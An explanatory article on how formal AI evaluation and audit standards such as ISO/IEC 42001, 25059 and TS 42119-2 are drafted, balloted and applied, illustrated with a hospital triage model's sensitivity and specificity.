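# Formal standards for AI evaluation and audit metrics: how they are made and what stands in the way

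## What is a formal standard, and what can it fix about testing or auditing AI?

A formal standard is a document from a recognised organisation that sets out agreed terms, methods or requirements for many parties to use in the same way. Standards cover things like the gauge of railway track and the management of information security, and standards bodies have been writing them for artificial intelligence since before 2020. Much of the international work happens in SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42), a subcommittee run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee, JTC 21, which writes standards to support the European Union's AI Act. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes guidance on AI risk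 and takes part in standards work.

A standard for railway gauge needs little enforcement, because a train cannot run across a break in gauge. Roberts and Ziosi point out in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, which draws on 50 interviews with experts in AI standards, that AI companies seldom need their systems to work together. Most AI standards therefore aim at safety and ethics, or at letting one set of practices satisfy several governments. A developer that ignores such a standard can usually keep selling, so a law or an important customer has to give it a reason to comply, and lawmakers and customers both want something they can check.

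### What makes a document a standard

In ISO and IEC's definition, a standard is a document that rests on consensus and has the approval of a recognised body. It sets out rules, guidance or characteristics for activities or for what they produce. It is meant for repeated use and is intended to achieve the best degree of order in a given context. The definition comes from ISO/IEC's *Standardization and related activities* (2004), a vocabulary better known as Guide 2, which is still in force. The entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, IEC's online dictionary, uses the same wording.

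WMIA's *US/TAG Glossary*, written for American participants in ISO work, defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. A text can therefore reach consensus even if some members still dislike it. Each standards body also adds its own voting rules.

Standards and regulations can look much the same on the page, but they differ in authority. HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions*, from the Croatian standards body, classes both as "normative documents", along with codes of practice. A legislature or agency adopts a regulation and can punish those who break it, whereas a standard is voluntary until somebody makes it binding. Governments often do this by citing a standard in legislation, which, as Roberts and Ziosi note, turns a voluntary text into a legal obligation. The European Union uses a softer device,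 the presumption of conformity, under which following certain standards counts as meeting the legal requirements they cover. ICC's *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, states that a standard can help people carry out a regulation but cannot extend it.

A company policy lacks the consensus that a formal standard requires. Several AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they will handle dangerous capabilities in their models, and each company can rewrite its own framework without anyone else's agreement. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, may be widely used without formal approval. Researchers adopt it because their colleagues report scores on it.

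The boundary between formal standards and other guidance is blurry. Roberts and Ziosi note that engineering consortia such as MLCommons, and government AI safety institutes, now produce benchmarks and guidance that often work much like formal standards. Some scholars would call these standards too. Roberts and Ziosi cite a 2011 definition by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli that covers any expert body's rules on quality or performance, whether they bind in law or only in practice. Roberts and Ziosi don't use this definition because it includes too many kinds of document to analyse together. That seems reasonable, but it excludes benchmarks, and a benchmark that every laboratory reports may well shape AI development more than a formal standard that few people have bought.

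### Requirements, recommendations and document types

How binding a sentence in a standard is depends on its verb. ISO's drafting guidance, which the American standards body ANSI hosts, uses "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permission. For example, a standard might say that a provider shall record which version of the model it tested, should repeat the test on data from a second site, and may use synthetic data. A provider that kept no record of the version would violate the standard. One that kept the record but tested at only one site would still comply, whether or not it used synthetic data.

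This is why an auditor can audit only requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard for this field, defines an audit as a process for obtaining information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils "specified requirements". Somebody has to define those requirements before the audit starts, or the auditor would not know what information to collect. They need not come from a standard. ISO's web page for general readers, also titled *Conformity assessment*, lists contracts among the possible sources. A customer who cares about the second site can write that recommendation into the contract, and an auditor can then check it.

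A requirement that uses "shall" can still be too vague for a useful audit, because ISO/IEC allow specified requirements to be detailed or general. For example, "The provider shall ensure adequate robustness" is a correctly worded requirement, but two competent auditors could reach opposite findings on it.

Standards bodies also publish several kinds of document, which differ in force and in how much agreement they reflect. ISO describes International Standards as its core product. A Technical Specification covers a subject that is still developing, or one on which members cannot yet agree on an International Standard. ISO publishes it for immediate use, collects feedback, and may later turn it into an International Standard. A Technical Report provides only information, which might include survey data, experimental results or an account of the state of the art. A Publicly Available Specification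 responds to an urgent need, and ISO must convert or withdraw it within six years.

A document's type is only a rough guide to how binding it is. The type mostly reflects how settled the subject is, so an auditor still has to check the verbs to see whether the document sets requirements. An International Standard can consist of guidance, as ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management does, which leaves an auditor no requirements to check. A Technical Specification can contain requirements even though there is weaker agreement behind it.

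### Five things a standard can fix

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a triage model, software that sorts arriving emergency patients by urgency. Its maker runs the model on the records of 1,000 past patients, 100 of whom needed urgent care. The model flags 90 of those 100 as urgent, along with 180 of the 900 who could have waited.

A metric is a defined way of turning such results into a number. Sensitivity is the share of urgent patients whom the model flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent patients whom it does not flag, here 720 out of 900, or 80%. If other makers run their models on the same 1,000 records under the same scoring rule, the records and the rule together form a benchmark (some ISO texts use that word for a reference value instead). If the model also writes a short explanation of each decision, a simple count cannot grade the text, so the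 hospital needs a rubric, a set of written criteria that a person or another model uses to mark it. One criterion might be whether the explanation names the symptom that decided the case. Rubrics can also grade an organisation's conduct. A pass mark, which standards often call a threshold or an acceptance criterion, is the score that the system must reach for the hospital to accept it.

A standard can specify different parts of this arrangement, and published AI documents already cover five of them. Most of these documents appear in *International Standards on AI*, a list that the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) updated in October 2026.

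- Vocabulary: ISO/IEC 22989 defines basic terms such as AI system, bias and robustness.
- A metric: ISO/IEC 5259-2 sets out measures of the quality of the data behind a machine learning system.
- A test method: ISO/IEC (2022), a Technical Specification numbered TS 4213, gives methodologies for measuring how well a model classifies things, and so bears directly on a triage model.
- An organisation's processes: ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work.
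- The competence of auditors: ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

A metric is harder to separate from its test method than the list implies. A reported sensitivity of 90% means little unless the reader knows who decided which patients were urgent, and on what evidence. If a standard fixed the formula but not the method, two laboratories could publish numbers under the same name that nobody could compare.

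### Who tests, who audits, who certifies

The hospital now has the maker's figures and wants assurance about them. Four activities can provide it, and people outside the field tend to confuse them.

Testing concerns the model. ISO/IEC define it as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. The maker's run on 1,000 records is a first-party test, because the maker supplies the product. If the hospital repeats the test on its own patients, that is a second-party test, because the hospital has a user's interest in the result. A third-party test requires a laboratory that is independent of the maker and has no such interest. A test by an outside laboratory still counts as second-party if the laboratory acts on the hospital's behalf and under its control. ISO/IEC also give regulators who protect consumers as an example of a second party, because they represent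 the interests of users.

An audit can examine a product or a service, but in this example it examines the company that makes the model. An auditor visits the company, reads its risk records and complaint logs, talks to staff, and compares the findings with the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001. The same three labels apply, so a consultant paid by the maker to run its internal audit is doing first-party work, even though the consultant works for another firm.

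Certification is the written statement that may follow the audit. Only a third party can certify, in this case a certification body, which is typically the organisation that carried out the audit. If the maker itself states that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, that is a "declaration". ISO issues no certificates, so the common phrase "certified by ISO" is always wrong, and it does not let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. ISO/IEC note that a certificate carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own, and the body that issued it can suspend or withdraw it if the maker stops meeting the requirements.

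Accreditation is meant to give the hospital a reason to trust the certifier. An accreditation body examines the certification body and attests to its competence, its impartiality and the consistency of its work. It can check certifiers of AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42006. Laboratories can be accredited too. Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO cautions that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated became the single international organisation at the top of this chain, replacing two that had divided the field, according to a page of the same name from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM).

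The hospital might end up with a laboratory's report on the model and an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the maker, but neither is a substitute for the other. That standard is a management system standard, so its requirements concern how an organisation runs its processes. A maker could meet all of them, document its testing impeccably, and still sell a model that misses a third of urgent patients.

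### Measuring without a pass mark

The laboratory's report is also not enough for the hospital to decide what to buy. Suppose it confirms the maker's figures of 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and the maker then offers a second setting of the same model that raises the alarm more readily. On the same 1,000 records, this setting flags 98 of the 100 urgent patients and 360 of the other 900, so sensitivity rises to 98% while specificity drops to 60%. Eight more urgent patients get prompt attention, but there are 180 more false alarms. A standard could specify the sample, the formulas, the definition of "urgent" and the way to report uncertainty, but which setting the hospital should buy, if either, would still depend on how many nurses are on duty and what happens to a patient whom the model misses.

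The share of flags that are correct also depends on the mix of patients. At the first setting, 90 of the model's 270 flags are correct, or one in three. If the model is used in a clinic where only 20 patients in 1,000 are urgent, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it will flag 18 urgent patients and 196 others. Only about one flag in twelve will then be correct, and staff may well start to ignore the flags.

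Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that a standard for AI as a whole can require an organisation to measure robustness and can define the families of tests. They argue that it cannot set performance thresholds that make sense in every sector, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards supply the methods and that separate profiles for each sector supply the thresholds. In their example of clinical triage, a profile would set minimum sensitivity and specificity for stated ranges of prevalence (the share of patients who have the condition). A profile for rail transport could reuse the same tests with entirely different thresholds.

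The argument is about what general standards can sensibly do, so other standards could still set pass marks. The Guide 2 definition allows a standard to contain one if enough of the interested parties can agree on the number. Where they have not agreed, two laboratories can follow the same standard exactly and both report 90%, but the hospital must still decide whether ten missed patients in a hundred are too many.

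## How does a proposed AI metric become an international standard?

Suppose a national standards body wants an international standard for measuring how many urgent patients a triage model misses. Its proposal would go through several drafts and ballots, and other countries could change the text or stop the proposal at each step. ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in Part 1 of their Directives. The 2026 edition is the first to give the two organisations a single set of rules. A subcommittee called SC 42 does most of the work on AI.

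### The committee

SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its members are national standards bodies, not companies or individual experts. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), it has 49 participating members, which commit to active work, and 26 observing members, which follow the work and can comment. Each country has one vote, so a country with several large AI developers has the same say as a country with none. More than 800 experts contribute to the committee's work. Outside organisations with liaison status can comment but not vote. Those in the highest category can also propose projects, as the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, has already done.

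By September 2025, SC 42 had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more. Its five working groups cover foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, use cases and applications, and computational approaches. It also has six active joint groups with other committees, two of which bear directly on evaluation. One, with the ISO/IEC subcommittee for software engineering, writes standards for testing AI systems. The other, with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, works on schemes for checking AI systems against stated requirements.

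The difficulties the committee lists in its plan come largely from growth. It has had to take on new projects while finishing old ones well, bring newcomers up to speed, and deal with "call fatigue" among people with too many overlapping meetings. It has also wanted more consumer and civil society voices, closer ties with committees for particular industries, and a better response to needs specific to AI. It also lists how the agreements that coordinate international and European standards work apply to CEN and CENELEC. The committee describes these challenges as "successfully resolved", which seems generous, since its remedy for call fatigue was a survey of members and it concedes that the problems may persist.

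The backlog is also large. Only eight of the 40 documents had come out since the previous plan. At that pace, the 61 open projects would take more than seven years to finish, although 17 of them were new and the pace may pick up as they mature.

### From an idea to a committee draft

A subject that is too immature for a timetable can start in an optional preliminary stage. If it does not become a proposal within 24 months, it is removed from the programme. SC 42 registered one such item, ISO/IEC's *Evaluation metrics for AI use cases and applications*, on 2 November 2023. The item's number does not appear in ISO's 2026 list of the committee's projects, so the idea may have lapsed or moved into another project.

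The triage metric would formally begin as a new work item proposal. The proposer has to justify the project, nominate a leader for it and supply at least an outline, preferably a first draft. (NIST has begun writing preliminary drafts for standards bodies to use in this way.) The participating members then have 12 weeks to vote, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. Approval takes two-thirds of those voting, and a vote against counts only if the member gives a reason. In a committee of SC 42's size, at least five of the members in favour must also nominate experts to do the work. A popular metric can fail this second condition if too few countries have anyone free to write it. If the proposal falls short only on experts, the proposer can ask for a further four-week ballot to find more.

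In the preparatory stage, experts in a working group write a working draft and revise it until they reach consensus. This stage has no fixed ballot, but the experts work out much of the technical content during it. For the triage metric, they would have to decide who counts as an urgent patient, who makes that judgement and how to draw the sample. Significantly expanding the scope requires a two-thirds vote of the participating members.

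The text then becomes a committee draft, and national bodies have eight to 16 weeks to comment on it. The committee must respond to every comment. It may send out revised drafts until the chair judges that the participating members have reached consensus, or until it abandons or defers the project. If the chair is unsure whether a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote may settle the matter. The chair can skip this stage when the experts already agree.

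The chair therefore has considerable discretion. The committee's leaders judge whether an objection amounts to the "sustained opposition" that consensus rules out, and they decide case by case whose interests count. Objectors must state their view on record at meetings and maintain it. The leaders must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but they don't have to succeed. If emergency doctors opposed the definition of "urgent" to the end, the chair could record their opposition and continue with the draft. Parties with sustained objections can appeal.

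### The two ballots

At the enquiry stage, all national bodies have 12 weeks to vote on the draft, whether or not they belong to SC 42. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

Suppose all 49 of SC 42's participating members vote yes or no, and nobody else votes. Two-thirds of 49 is 32.7, so 33 yes votes would satisfy the first condition. But that would leave 16 votes against the draft, and no more than a quarter of the votes, or 12, can be against it. The draft therefore needs at least 37 yes votes.

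Votes from other countries can change this, because they count only towards the second condition. If 15 of them voted yes, the 16 votes against would be exactly a quarter of 64, and 33 votes from participating members would be enough. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count. A draft with 36 votes for and 13 against would fail, but if one of the 13 gave no technical reason, it would pass with 12 valid votes against out of 48. A country that wants to block a metric therefore has to explain what is wrong with it. Countries also cannot vote yes on condition that the committee changes the text.

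A draft that passes the enquiry ballot without technical changes goes straight to publication. CEN and CENELEC have adopted a similar shortcut to speed up their work for the AI Act. If the committee makes technical changes, it can move on to the final draft or hold one more enquiry ballot, which lasts eight weeks. If the draft fails, the committee can hold another enquiry ballot, return the draft to the committee stage, cancel it, or turn it into a draft Technical Specification. SC 42 is now doing the reverse with ISO/IEC TS 4213, the Technical Specification for measuring how well a model classifies things. It is turning the specification into an International Standard that also covers regression, clustering and recommendation, and ISO lists the new draft at the start of the enquiry stage.

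The approval stage is a six-week vote on the final draft, under the same two conditions. The committee can no longer make technical changes, so a country that dislikes one formula has to accept or reject the whole document. If the draft fails, the committee can submit a modified version, publish a Technical Specification instead or give up. If the draft passes, it is published within six weeks.

Every published standard has a "stability date", until which users can expect it to stay the same. For a first edition, this is at most five years after publication. Before then the committee reviews the document and decides whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it, and each confirmation can last up to 12 years. The committee can start a revision earlier, but the new text has to go through drafting and voting again. It cannot use the quicker correction procedure to update information that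 has merely gone out of date.

### Time limits and shorter routes

A project normally has 36 months from entering the work programme to reach the approval stage. The central office automatically cancels a project that misses this deadline, and also cancels one that has not reached the enquiry stage six months before it. An International Standard can get a single extension of up to 12 months. The 36 months exclude the initial proposal ballot and up to 24 weeks at the end for circulating, voting on and publishing the final draft. With these included, a project that used its full allowance would take about three years and eight months, or a year more with the full extension.

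Time spent on interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories try out the same method, does not count towards the limit. The committee can therefore check whether a new metric gives the same result in different laboratories without risking cancellation.

The Directives do not list shorter tracks for International Standards, but ISO's project lists include labels that seem to refer to them. ISO (2025) marked an SC 42 specification on text collections "SDT 36", and ISO (2026) marked one on human resource metrics "SDT 24". The numbers are apparently months. A committee can save more time by choosing another type of document, since the other types skip the enquiry ballot and need fewer votes.

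| Document | Main ballots | Yes votes needed if all 49 participating members vote, and nobody else does | Can it contain requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | 12-week enquiry, then usually a six-week final vote | 37 | Yes |
| Technical Specification | One eight-week vote | 33 | Yes |
| Publicly Available Specification | One eight-week vote | 25 | Yes |
| Technical Report | One eight-week vote | 25 | No |

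Drafts sometimes need a second ballot even on the shorter routes. ISO lists a draft specification on the verification and validation of AI systems as 42119-3.2, where the ".2" marks a repeat vote.

A bare majority can publish a Publicly Available Specification that contains requirements, although only as a stopgap. Two competing specifications on the same subject can coexist, so a committee split between two triage metrics could publish both and leave hospitals to choose.

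The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, also writes standards. Its standards board authorises a project, a working group writes the draft, and a balloting group votes on it. The voters are individual engineers in some projects and companies or other organisations in others. At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and 75% of those voting yes or no must approve. ISO/IEC's quarter rule requires the same level of approval, but from countries. Experts who join an IEEE ballot do not need to persuade a national committee first. IEEE used this process to produce IEEE 2937, a standard for benchmarking the speed and power consumption of AI servers. ISO/IEC can also adopt an outside organisation's document as a Publicly Available Specification.

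### What consensus does to the content

Suppose some countries want the triage standard to demand a sensitivity of at least 95%, while others would accept 90% and a few think hospitals should decide. The project leader needs 37 votes and can seek them without settling on a figure. The text could require each maker to set and document its own minimum. It could also offer the two figures as options, mention them in a note, or move them to an informative annex, which is not binding. Each approach is easier to agree on than a single figure but gives the hospital less to rely on.

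It is hard to check how often this happens because committee drafts seldom circulate widely. One exception is the draft of TR 42106, a Technical Report on matching AI benchmarks to the complexity and use of each system. SC 42's trustworthiness group began work on the report on 5 May 2023, according to the project page of DIN, the German standards body. ISO/IEC's committee draft, *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (2024), followed. National bodies voted on the final draft from 22 December 2025 to 16 February 2026, and ISO/IEC published the 21-page report on 20 July 2026.

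That is more than three years for a Technical Report, which should be the easiest kind of document to agree on. It needs only a simple majority, and it cannot contain requirements, recommendations or permissions, so companies have nothing to comply with. A country that thinks a metric is flawed can accept a report that describes it, but has more reason to resist a standard that obliges its companies to use it.

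Several statements in TR 42106 became weaker between the 2024 draft and the final draft. The 2024 draft said that AI systems "must be validated" with an approach that takes account of the people and organisations around them. The final draft says they "are best validated" that way. The 2024 draft also warned that management system standards cannot produce trustworthy products by themselves and "must be supplemented" by technical standards. A later version changed this to "can be supplemented", and the final draft omits the warning.

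The final draft also cut a passage more closely related to pass marks. In the later version, this passage noted that ISO's management system standards do not include target values, and suggested that benchmarks could serve as thresholds for an organisation's controls. A sentence elsewhere in the final draft still says that organisations can use benchmarks in such controls, but it does not mention thresholds.

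The ban on requirements in Technical Reports probably explains some of these changes, since an editor would have to remove a "must" whatever the members thought of it. But it doesn't explain why other claims were softened. The 2024 draft asserted that existing metrics concentrate on whether a system performs its function "to the exclusion of" reliability, security and other qualities. The final draft says more cautiously that measures of these qualities "appear not to be addressed". Neither wording states a requirement, so a Technical Report could have used either. Some blunt criticism did survive. Both drafts fault risk-based classification, which the EU AI Act uses, for reducing a complex risk to a single dimension.

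The drafts offer modest support for the idea that firm statements soften before publication, but they cannot show what happens to a disputed minimum score, because neither contains one. Both list several measures for classification without choosing one, so there is no sign that a list of options replaced a single preferred metric. A better test would compare successive drafts of an International Standard that had once included a minimum score.

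Content also goes missing for reasons other than disagreement. An editor's note in the 2024 draft assigned a contributor, identified only as "DW", to write about the challenges of benchmarking complex, adaptive systems, partly from the perspective of control theory. The final draft's passage on such systems still does not discuss control theory.

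## Which older management and quality standards have been adapted to AI?

The main AI standards on management, quality, testing and safety each build on older standards. ISO/IEC 42001 takes its structure from ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. ISO/IEC 25059 extends a model of software quality, and ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 extends a series on software testing. ISO/IEC TR 5469 examines how far the safety engineering in IEC 61508 can be applied to AI. Adapting older standards saves committees time, and companies and auditors already know how to use them. But much of the older material assumes that someone specified in advance what the product should do, which is often not the case with machine learning.

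### Management systems

ISO 9001 sets requirements for how an organisation runs its work so that its products consistently meet customers' needs. The requirements follow the plan-do-check-act cycle, in which an organisation sets objectives and plans how to reach them, carries out the plan, measures the results, and corrects whatever went wrong before starting again. ISO's management system standards now share clause numbers, titles and much of their wording, so a company with one system can add a second without writing a separate set of procedures.

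ISO/IEC 27001 uses the same structure and adds an annex of controls, which are measures that change a risk, such as limiting who can open a file. An organisation doesn't have to use every control. It assesses its own risks, chooses controls to treat them, and checks the annex for any it has missed. It then writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it needs and justifies what it has included and left out.

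ISO/IEC 42001 copies the cycle, the clauses and the idea of the annex. Its text appears in full in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an identical Indian edition. For the company that makes the triage model, the clauses would work like this:

- Clause 4, context: the company identifies the model's intended purpose, its own role and the people with an interest in the model. It also sets the boundary of the management system, which may cover only part of the company.
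- Clause 5, leadership: top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
- Clause 6, planning: the company decides which risks are acceptable, assesses the ones it faces and plans how to treat them. It also sets objectives, which have to be measurable only "if practicable".
- Clause 7, support: it provides resources, competent staff and properly managed documents.
- Clause 8, operation: it carries out the plans, and repeats the risk assessment at planned intervals or when something significant changes.
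- Clause 9, performance evaluation: it monitors results and audits itself, and top managers review the findings.
- Clause 10, improvement: it corrects failures to meet requirements and looks for their causes.

The largest addition for AI is the impact assessment. Information security is mainly about protecting information that an organisation holds, whereas a triage model can harm patients who have never heard of the company that made it. ISO/IEC 42001 therefore requires the company to assess how the model's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, and to consider the results in its risk assessment. The standard's 38 controls are also specific to AI. They are grouped under nine headings and cover the origin of data, event logs, suppliers and a process for reporting concerns, among other matters.

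Control A.6.2.4 covers verification and validation. Suppose the company finds in its risk assessment that the model may miss urgent patients who describe their symptoms vaguely. The company estimates how likely this is and how badly it could hurt them, then compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, the company may select A.6.2.4, enter it in the statement of applicability and include it in a treatment plan. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

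Under the control, the company must define and document how it will verify and validate the model, and specify criteria for using those measures. The accompanying guidance covers test methods, test data representative of the intended use, release criteria and acceptable error rates. The company might require a sensitivity of 90% on records with vague descriptions, run the test and keep the results. An auditor could then ask for the risk assessment, the statement of applicability, the treatment plan, the test criteria, the results and the record of the managers' review.

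The auditor can check that these records exist, agree with one another and match what staff do, but the company set the 90% requirement itself. If the model reaches only 85%, the guidance recommends reconsidering or managing the deficiencies, including those in the performance requirements. The company could retrain the model or restrict its use, but it could also lower the requirement to 85% and have its managers accept the extra risk.

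The company also chooses the metric. In the guidance's example, an organisation picks the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, and sets its own target for it. On the 1,000 patient records in the earlier example, the model's first setting misses ten urgent patients and has an F1 score of about 0.49. The setting that flags more patients misses two, but its score is about 0.35. A company that relied on F1 would prefer the setting that misses five times as many urgent patients. The guidance bases the choice of metric on the impact of both kinds of error, but the company judges that impact.

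The controls are also less binding than the "shall" in each one suggests, because the annex does not require organisations to use them all. By a simple count, 25 of the 38 involve documenting something, and none contains a performance figure. Some information security controls are easier to check, such as whether a company encrypts its laptops. An auditor who finds that a company has "defined and documented" its data preparation methods still has to judge whether those methods are any good.

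SC 42 has begun work on ISO/IEC 42003, which gives guidance on implementing ISO/IEC 42001, according to ISO's project list. Europe has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, and SIST's *Information technology* (2026) is the Slovenian edition. JTC 21 has a separate standard, EN 18286, for the quality management that the AI Act requires.

### Two meanings of risk

The risk assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 follows the steps of ISO 31000, ISO's general guidance on risk management: identify risks, analyse them, evaluate them against criteria and treat them. ISO/IEC 23894 applies the same approach to AI. BSI's *Information technology* (2024), the British edition of ISO/IEC 23894, covers the principles, framework and processes an organisation needs when it uses AI.

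ISO/IEC 23894 mostly adds knowledge of where AI risks come from. An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists seven sources of risk, including complex surroundings, poor data, hardware faults and a lack of transparency, and refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for the details. The list also includes immature technology, because nobody yet knows its limits, and mature technology, because people become complacent about it.

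The adapted standards define risk differently. ISO/IEC 42001 follows ISO 31000 in defining it as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. The testing specification TS 42119-2 defines it as the probability of a negative event combined with its severity, which is closer to what safety engineers mean. A chance that the triage model will shorten waiting times by more than expected is a risk under ISO/IEC 42001 but not under TS 42119-2, although SC 42 worked on both documents. ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation adopt a definition suited to its sector. This avoids a contradiction, but two certified companies may be measuring different things when they assess risk.

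### Software quality

The ISO/IEC 25000 family, often called SQuaRE, divides software quality into characteristics such as reliability and security, and divides each of these into sub-characteristics. Reliability, for example, includes availability and recoverability. A buyer can use the list to check whether a specification has left anything out. Other documents in the family supply measures for the listed items.

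ISO/IEC 25059 keeps this structure and changes some of the items for AI. ISO/IEC (2023) published the first edition on 28 June 2023 and marked it for revision on 31 October. The enquiry ballot on the draft second edition, which appears in Europe as CEN's *Software engineering* (2025), closed in March 2026. Publication is due in July 2027.

| Part of the model | Item added or changed for AI | What it describes | Edition |
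|---|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | Functional correctness (changed) | How far the system gives correct results with the precision needed | 2023 |
| Functional suitability | Functional adaptability | How far it can learn from data or its earlier actions and use this in later predictions | 2023 |
| Interaction capability | User controllability | Whether a user can intervene appropriately and in time | 2023 |
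| Interaction capability | Transparency | Whether the people concerned receive appropriate information about the system | 2023 |
| Reliability | Robustness | Whether the system stays correct when circumstances change | 2023 |
| Security | Intervenability | Whether an operator can step in soon enough to prevent harm | 2023 |
| Performance efficiency | Environmental sustainability | Whether ecosystems keep functioning for present and future generations | Draft |
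| Quality in use | Transparency; societal and ethical risk mitigation | How the system affects people when they use it | 2023 |
| AI services | Traceability; service adaptability; customisability | The quality of the service and support that users receive | Draft |

Several other changes in the draft come from updates to the general software models. "Usability" is now "interaction capability", "portability" is now "flexibility", and safety is a new, ninth characteristic of product quality. Intervenability remains under security, which is odd because its definition is about preventing harm.

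Correctness is the item that fits AI least well. Developers of ordinary software treat a wrong answer as a fault to repair. According to CEN's draft, AI systems, particularly those that use machine learning, do not usually give correct results in all observed circumstances. For AI, correctness therefore means how often the system is right.

The draft defines robustness as the degree to which a system stays correct "under any circumstances", which nobody could test. A usable test would have to name the circumstances, such as records with missing blood pressure readings. Functional adaptability is even harder to score, because more of it is not always better. According to the draft, a highly adaptable system's previous choices can make unhelpful outcomes more likely. For example, a triage model that retrains on hospital records might learn from the poor outcomes of patients it had sent to the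 back of the queue.

TS 25058, *Systems and software engineering — Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation (SQuaRE)* (ISO/IEC, 2024), gives guidance on evaluating each item. It contains no exact measurements or thresholds because, according to its introduction, these vary from system to system. For some items, such as compatibility, it does little more than refer readers to 2016 measures for general software. It covers correctness in much more detail, and the methods it recommends include expert panels, field trials and comparison with whatever the AI system is replacing. It also recommends that developers and "the business users" together choose the final settings, such as the cut-off at which a classifier raises the alarm. This advice would apply to the hospital's choice between two settings of the triage model, although it is unclear whether nurses or patients count as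 business users. SC 42 is now turning TS 25058 into an International Standard, and has added the word "measurement" to the working title.

This flexibility makes it easy to comply with the framework. *AI Evaluation and ISO Standards* (Trenta, 2024) compared it with several existing evaluations, including HELM, a Stanford benchmark that tested 36 language models with 57 measures in 42 scenarios, and Papers with Code, a website that charted the scores reported in research papers. Trenta concluded that both were compliant, though HELM perhaps unintentionally. A framework that two such different projects can satisfy probably rules out very little.

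Trenta also describes a way to combine many measurements into a single quality score, Q:

Q = Σᵢ Wᵢ · Σⱼ (Mᵢⱼ / Bᵢⱼ)

Here M is a measurement, B is the best value on record for that measurement, and W is the weight the evaluator gives each characteristic. Suppose the hospital applies the formula to sensitivity and specificity, and uses the better result from the triage model's two settings as B for each. The ranking of the settings then depends on the weights. With equal weights, the first setting scores higher, 0.96 to 0.88. If sensitivity counts four times as much as specificity, the more sensitive setting scores higher, 0.95 to 0.93.

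Trenta points out that an organisation can always measure one product against its own targets. Comparing products is much harder, because models that perform the same task can differ in their algorithms, training data and settings. A model that keeps learning may not even match its own earlier results, which is one reason some manufacturers sell devices with "frozen" models. Trenta found only one standard that specifies both a scenario and a target value. It comes from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and covers AI processors. One of its targets is 74.9% accuracy for a particular image recognition network on a particular dataset.

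### Software testing

The ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series applies to any software and covers testing concepts, processes, documentation and test design techniques. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), extends the series to AI. Anyone who follows the new specification must use the processes and documentation of the older series.

Testers first identify what could go wrong, then rank the possibilities by likelihood and severity and choose tests to address them. If the main worry is that the triage model learned from unrepresentative patients, for instance, they would check how well its training data represent the people who come to the hospital. Some risks need a different remedy, such as a contingency plan, because no test would reduce them.

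Software testers usually test individual units first, then the connections between them, then the complete system, and finally whether users accept it. ISO/IEC add two levels after unit testing. Data quality testing examines the data behind the model, and model testing checks whether the model performs acceptably in its intended use. A system with several models needs both for each one. Testers also have to repeat the initial model tests periodically after release, because new cases, such as next winter's patients, may differ from those in the original data.

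All of this depends on knowing the right answer, and testers call the source of right answers a test oracle. For payroll software, the oracle could be the official tax table. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical edition of TR 5469, explains why machine learning often lacks one. Developers select training data instead of writing a specification, so what the model should do is implicit in the data. If the triage model misclassifies a patient, it has not violated any written specification.

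The usual substitute is a set of records that people have labelled. Developers call these labels "ground truth", but ISO/IEC notes in its definition that they do not always match the real world. If the doctors who labelled the triage records tended to overlook heart attacks in women, a model that repeated their mistake would pass. When the model writes an explanation, there may be no single right answer to use as the label.

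Testers have several ways to manage without a complete oracle, and each has gaps:

- Metamorphic testing checks relationships between answers. Changing a patient's temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit should not change the triage decision, and neither should reordering the list of symptoms. A model that is consistently wrong can still pass.
- Back-to-back testing compares the model with another system that does the same job. If developers trained both on the same data, the two are likely to share the same errors.
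- An expert panel reviews the model's results, but its members may disagree and can examine only so many cases.
- Simulation generates cases whose right answers are known in advance, but the results are only as good as the simulator.

Testers also find it harder to tell when they have tested an AI system enough. With ordinary software, they can judge this by how much of the code their tests have run, because different parts of the code tend to handle different parts of the problem. But processing a single patient record may run almost all the code in a neural network. TR 5469 warns that many established techniques, including some in functional safety standards, are inefficient or even ineffective for this reason.

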